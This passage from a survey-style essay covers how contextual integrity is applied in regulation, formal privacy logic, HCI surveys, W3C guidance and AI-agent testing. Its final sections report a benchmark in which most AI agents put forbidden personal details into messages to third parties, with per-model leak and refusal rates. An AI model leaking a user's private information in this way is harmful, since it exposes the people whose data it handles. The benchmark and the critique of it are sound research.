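- the source of the information and how the business collects or processes it
- how clear and prominent the business's disclosures are
- how apparent it is to consumers that other companies are involved

This list is closer to the five parameters than the White House's 2015 draft bill was, because it covers where the data came from and, at least indirectly, who else receives them. But the regulations do not mention the theory, and the resemblance could have other sources. One is the FTC's 2012 standard, in which the consumer's relationship with the business was central. Another is European data protection law, under which the context of collection and the nature of the data are factors in whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

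California's test also leaves out the purposes and values of a social context, and it lets a company's own disclosures influence what counts as a reasonable expectation. If car buyers would not expect their dealer to sell their details to a broker, the dealer must get their consent first. This is stricter than the FTC's framework, under which offering an opt-out could be enough, but it still allows the sale whenever the buyer consents.

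## Use in privacy engineering and human-computer interaction research

Computer scientists worked with contextual integrity years before the White House and the FTC wrote about context. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expressed informational norms in formal logic so that a computer could check whether a flow of information broke them. Nissenbaum was one of the paper's four authors, so her influence on this work is certain, unlike her influence on the FTC. It is less clear how much of her theory engineers can use, because a program needs exact rules and the theory relies heavily on judgment.

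### Rules that a computer can check

In the 2006 logic, people in particular roles send each other messages that contain information about someone. A norm is a formula that is true or false of the record of these messages. The logic is temporal, meaning it can refer to earlier and later events, because many transmission principles depend on them. For example, American financial institutions must notify customers if they share certain data with outside companies, and sometimes the notice may come afterward.

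Norms in the logic are either positive or negative. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that a positive norm permits a transmission if a condition holds, while a negative norm forbids one unless a condition holds. A transmission must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it.

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, contains both kinds. It lets hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities" disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It also requires them, with a few exceptions, to get a patient's authorization before they disclose psychotherapy notes, which is a negative norm. Without the exceptions, the second rule looks roughly like this in the logic:

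$$\begin{aligned} &\text{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\wedge\text{contains}(m,q,t)\\ &\wedge\ \text{inrole}(p_1,\text{covered-entity})\wedge\text{inrole}(q,\text{patient})\\ &\wedge\ (t\in\text{psychotherapy-notes})\ \rightarrow\ \blacklozenge\,\text{send}(q,p_1,\text{authorization}) \end{aligned}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p_1$, $p_2$, $q$ | The sender, the recipient and the data subject |
| $m$, $t$ | The message and the type of information in it |
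| $\text{send}(p_1,p_2,m)$ | $p_1$ sends $m$ to $p_2$ |
| $\text{contains}(m,q,t)$ | $m$ contains information of type $t$ about $q$ |
| $\text{inrole}(q,\text{patient})$ | $q$ is acting as a patient |
| $\in$ | Belongs to the category |
| $\wedge$ | And |
| $\rightarrow$ | If everything before the arrow is true, what follows must be true too |
| $\blacklozenge$ | At some earlier time |

In words, if a covered entity sends anyone a patient's psychotherapy notes, the patient must already have sent the entity an authorization. The part after the arrow is the transmission principle.

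Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient's blood test results and psychotherapy notes to a new doctor. The treatment norm covers both because both are health information, so the hospital can send the test results. But a negative norm prohibits it from sending the notes unless the patient has authorized the disclosure.

Under the simplified formula, a single authorization would cover every later recipient, and the patient could never withdraw it. A fuller version would name the recipient and require that the patient had authorized the disclosure and had not since withdrawn authorization. Temporal logic can express this, and a financial privacy rule that lets customers opt out has much the same form.

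According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the 2006 team could write privacy norms in an expressive logic but could enforce only those that fit a simpler one. Datta's group later formalized every disclosure clause in HIPAA and in the main financial privacy law, and built a program that audits a hospital's records against the whole HIPAA privacy rule.

The program still cannot settle every case, so it checks what it can and leaves the rest to a human auditor. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if the hospital suspects a crime, but a log of messages does not show what anyone suspected.

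The logic's most important omission is that it has no test for whether a norm is legitimate. If someone replaced the rule above with one that lets hospitals sell psychotherapy notes, the program would enforce it in the same way. In a talk on this work, *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Datta (2018) described the 2006 paper as formalizing the "descriptive component" of the theory. People still have to evaluate interests, values and purposes before they write the rule.

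*Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the logic also depends on explicit norms and clearly defined roles. Hospitals and banks have both, but on a social network the same person may be a cousin, a colleague and a customer, with no written rules about what someone in each role may pass on.

Datta and colleagues later developed a policy language and a checking tool that Microsoft used on the systems behind its search engine, Bing. One sample policy bars using full IP addresses for advertising but allows using them to detect abuse, as long as nobody combines them with account information. The tool traces data through the company's programs and flags possible violations.

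These policies restrict the use of data rather than its flow, and Datta himself called them "quite far from CI flow norms". The Bing project is therefore good evidence that automated privacy checks can work in industry, but weak evidence that industry has adopted contextual integrity.

### Measuring what people accept

Researchers can ask people about norms that no law states. Much of this work belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and respond to computer systems. A common method is the factorial vignette survey, which systematically varies the elements of a short scenario to measure how each one changes people's judgments. The five parameters of contextual integrity suit this method because each can be an element of the scenario.

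*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe et al., 2018) applied the theory to smart home devices. In a typical scenario, a sleep monitor (the sender) sends audio (the information type) of its owner (the data subject) to its manufacturer (the recipient) if the owner has consented (the transmission principle). The researchers varied the device, information, recipient and condition to produce 3,840 different information flows.

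They recruited 1,731 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each person to rate some of the flows on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. Consent made flows more acceptable on average, while indefinite storage and use for advertising made them less acceptable.

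A manufacturer can learn more from these answers than from asking people whether they worry about smart homes. If people accept a flow to the owner's doctor but reject the same flow to an advertiser, the company knows that they object to the recipient and that collecting less data may not solve the problem. But people were judging hypothetical flows, many from devices they had never owned.

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) studied real information flows on 36 people's phones. The researchers modified Android to record each time an app used a permission to reach protected data, such as the phone's location. They collected 27 million data points, then interviewed the participants about particular requests. At least 80 percent would have blocked one or more requests, and overall the participants wanted to block over a third of those they considered.

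The field study shows how often ordinary software does things its users would refuse, which the survey could not, but it uses less of the theory. The researchers treated a violation of contextual integrity as access the user did not expect, so "context" meant the circumstances of a request, such as what the user was doing at the time. A permission request also shows only that an app obtained some data, not who received it from the app, and the FTC's test has a similar gap.

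Majority approval in either study cannot establish that a flow is appropriate. The smart-home scenarios concerned the device's owner. Most owners might accept a door lock that reports everyone's comings and goings to whoever installed it, but a tenant whose landlord installed the lock bears most of the risk and may be in the minority. Attitudes may also change slowly as a practice spreads, so a survey taken beforehand might have had a different result.

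To go further, researchers would have to ask how the flow affects tenants and whether it serves the purposes of a home, which HCI studies seldom do. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) write in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that work of this kind mostly uses quantitative methods to identify appropriate flows and rarely uses the full framework to evaluate them. Survey results are better suited to the first stage of an analysis, as evidence of existing norms.

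### Professional guidance

The theory also appears in guidance for working engineers. *Privacy Principles* (2025), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, cites Nissenbaum's 2004 article for the claim that privacy principles vary from context to context. It defines privacy much as she does: people have privacy in a context when the parties there follow that context's principles for handling personal data. It also criticizes the fair information practice principles for leaving too much of the work of protecting privacy to individuals.

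The document became a W3C Statement in May 2025. W3C gives this status to documents that it has formally reviewed and endorses but does not intend as standards. People writing new web standards should consult the principles, and reviewers use them to judge proposed features, so the document can influence how browsers are built.

W3C's definition of context requires less than Nissenbaum's. It defines a context as a physical or digital environment that people understand as distinct from others, and does not require it to have its own purposes or values. Browsers have to approximate even this, and by default they can treat each website as a separate context. That would stop a shoe shop from recognizing someone who had visited a separate pharmacy site, but would not separate a pharmacy and a bookshop on the same site. W3C asks browsers to make finer distinctions where they can.

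Browsers were already making it harder to track people across sites when W3C published the Statement, so a browser that follows the principles does not necessarily show Nissenbaum's influence.

The theory has also been part of professional training. The IAPP certifies privacy technologists through an exam, and its *CIPT Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2024) listed the ability to "apply the concept of Nissenbaum's Contextual Integrity" among the skills expected of candidates. This was one of five items in a group that accounted for one to three exam questions, so a candidate could pass with little knowledge of the theory.

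That syllabus took effect in September 2024 and may no longer be in force. The exam-preparation guide *New 2025-2026 CIPT Body of Knowledge* reports that the IAPP cut the syllabus from seven domains to five in September 2025 and removed entire topic areas. The 2024 listing shows that the profession's examiners considered the theory worth teaching then, but not whether they still test it.

Engineers and companies can know about Nissenbaum's work without applying it. Malkin (2023) introduced contextual integrity to security and privacy practitioners, describing it as popular with privacy researchers and arguing that it could be relevant to others. Osano, which sells privacy software, named a feature release after Nissenbaum, but the feature lets companies customize the text in a consent manager, a product for the notice-and-consent approach that she criticizes.

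### Testing AI agents

AI agents, which use language models to act for a user, have given engineers a new reason to use the theory. An agent that writes an email may have access to its user's calendar, shopping list and private messages, and has to decide what belongs in the email. Encryption and access controls will not solve this problem, because the user deliberately gave the agent access.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 such tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but these are on a shopping list that also contains personal items. Other scenarios use a vague request, such as "summarise my list", or a recipient who should not see something that would be fine to send to someone else. Each scenario specifies what the message must include and leave out.

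A program and a language model together check each message for the required and forbidden items. An agent counts as leaking if it includes even one forbidden item.

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked something | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% |
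| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The average leakage rate across the 15 agents was 67.9 percent, and 12 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the task required but also leaked the most. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked the least without refusing many tasks, so an agent can be useful and still leak relatively little. Three simple interventions reduced leakage on attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents better at including what was needed.

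The researchers automatically generated the scenarios behind these rates and kept those in which other agents had completed the task but shared too much. They describe the result as a stress test, whose rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often agents leak in everyday use.

### Does this work apply the theory?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argued in *Position* that computer scientists had applied contextual integrity inadequately in earlier research on language models. They reviewed nine studies against four requirements: treating privacy as appropriate flow, judging flows by the norms of a social context, specifying all five parameters, and evaluating whether those norms are legitimate.

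Shvartzshnaider and Duddu judged that eight of the nine studies failed the first requirement. Some studies counted any release of "private" information as a leak, and others treated privacy as sharing as little as possible or as obeying the law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu countered the legal view with the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. They also objected that many studies used "context" to mean the task at hand, without the roles, purposes and values of a social context.

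How a study defines appropriate sharing can change what its agent does. One of the reviewed studies instructed its agent to "share information that can help with the task". If a job application asked whether the candidate plans to have children, an agent following that instruction might answer, because the answer would help complete the form. An agent that considered the norms of hiring would have a reason to leave the field blank or ask the user first.

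Two of the teams that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticized had acknowledged that defining privacy norms was an open problem, and used general instructions for that reason. The theory may also be partly to blame. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, a survey of earlier computing research, identified many gaps in it and suggested that sharpening it could make it more useful to computer scientists. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also accept that the flaws they found do not make the earlier studies obsolete.

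It also seems too demanding to expect every benchmark study to evaluate the norms it uses. One group can test whether agents follow a norm while another considers whether the norm is good. The critique is strongest against studies that present their results as a measure of privacy without considering whether their norms are good.

Goel and Gurevych avoid some of these problems. They ask whether an item is appropriate for a particular recipient, rather than treating it as private in all circumstances. But in their benchmark, a disclosure counts as wrong because the scenario lists it as wrong. They describe manual checks that the scenarios are plausible and contain the listed items, but these checks do not establish that the underlying norms are legitimate or even widely shared.

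### Who should judge the flow?

Engineers also have to decide whether to let the language model judge each flow or to use explicit rules. In one design that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed, the agent uses an "information flow card" to help assess whether to share something with an outside party. In another, the agent can access only the data relevant to its task. In the office supplies example, such an agent could not access the personal items and so could not send them, provided the system had sorted the list correctly.

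A model can interpret a vague request and handle situations that nobody foresaw. But its output may change with small differences in the prompt's wording, and its behavior is hard to predict.

*The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes a way to build software that stops confidential data from leaving an organization. People write privacy norms as rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, and the system allows exactly the information flows that conform to them. Given the right rules, it would stop a professor from sending a student's medical record to a teaching assistant. The system always makes the same decision about the same flow, and an auditor can find the rule responsible.

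The system still has to recognize the file as a medical record and identify the teaching assistant. If the rules omit a legitimate flow, such as sending the record to a doctor in an emergency, the system blocks that flow too.

The two approaches can work together, with a model identifying the parameters of a flow and a rule determining whether to allow it. *GoldCoin* (Fan et al., 2024) describes health privacy cases in a notation much like the 2006 logic, with the purpose of the transmission added. In its example, a doctor sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor to plan treatment, which a HIPAA rule permits.

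For an agent, this combination seems safest where detailed law already exists and a mistake would be serious, as in healthcare. It would help less with the office shopping list, because no statute covers what a colleague may learn about someone's groceries. The designer would have to write a rule, let the model decide, or have the agent ask the user before sending anything.
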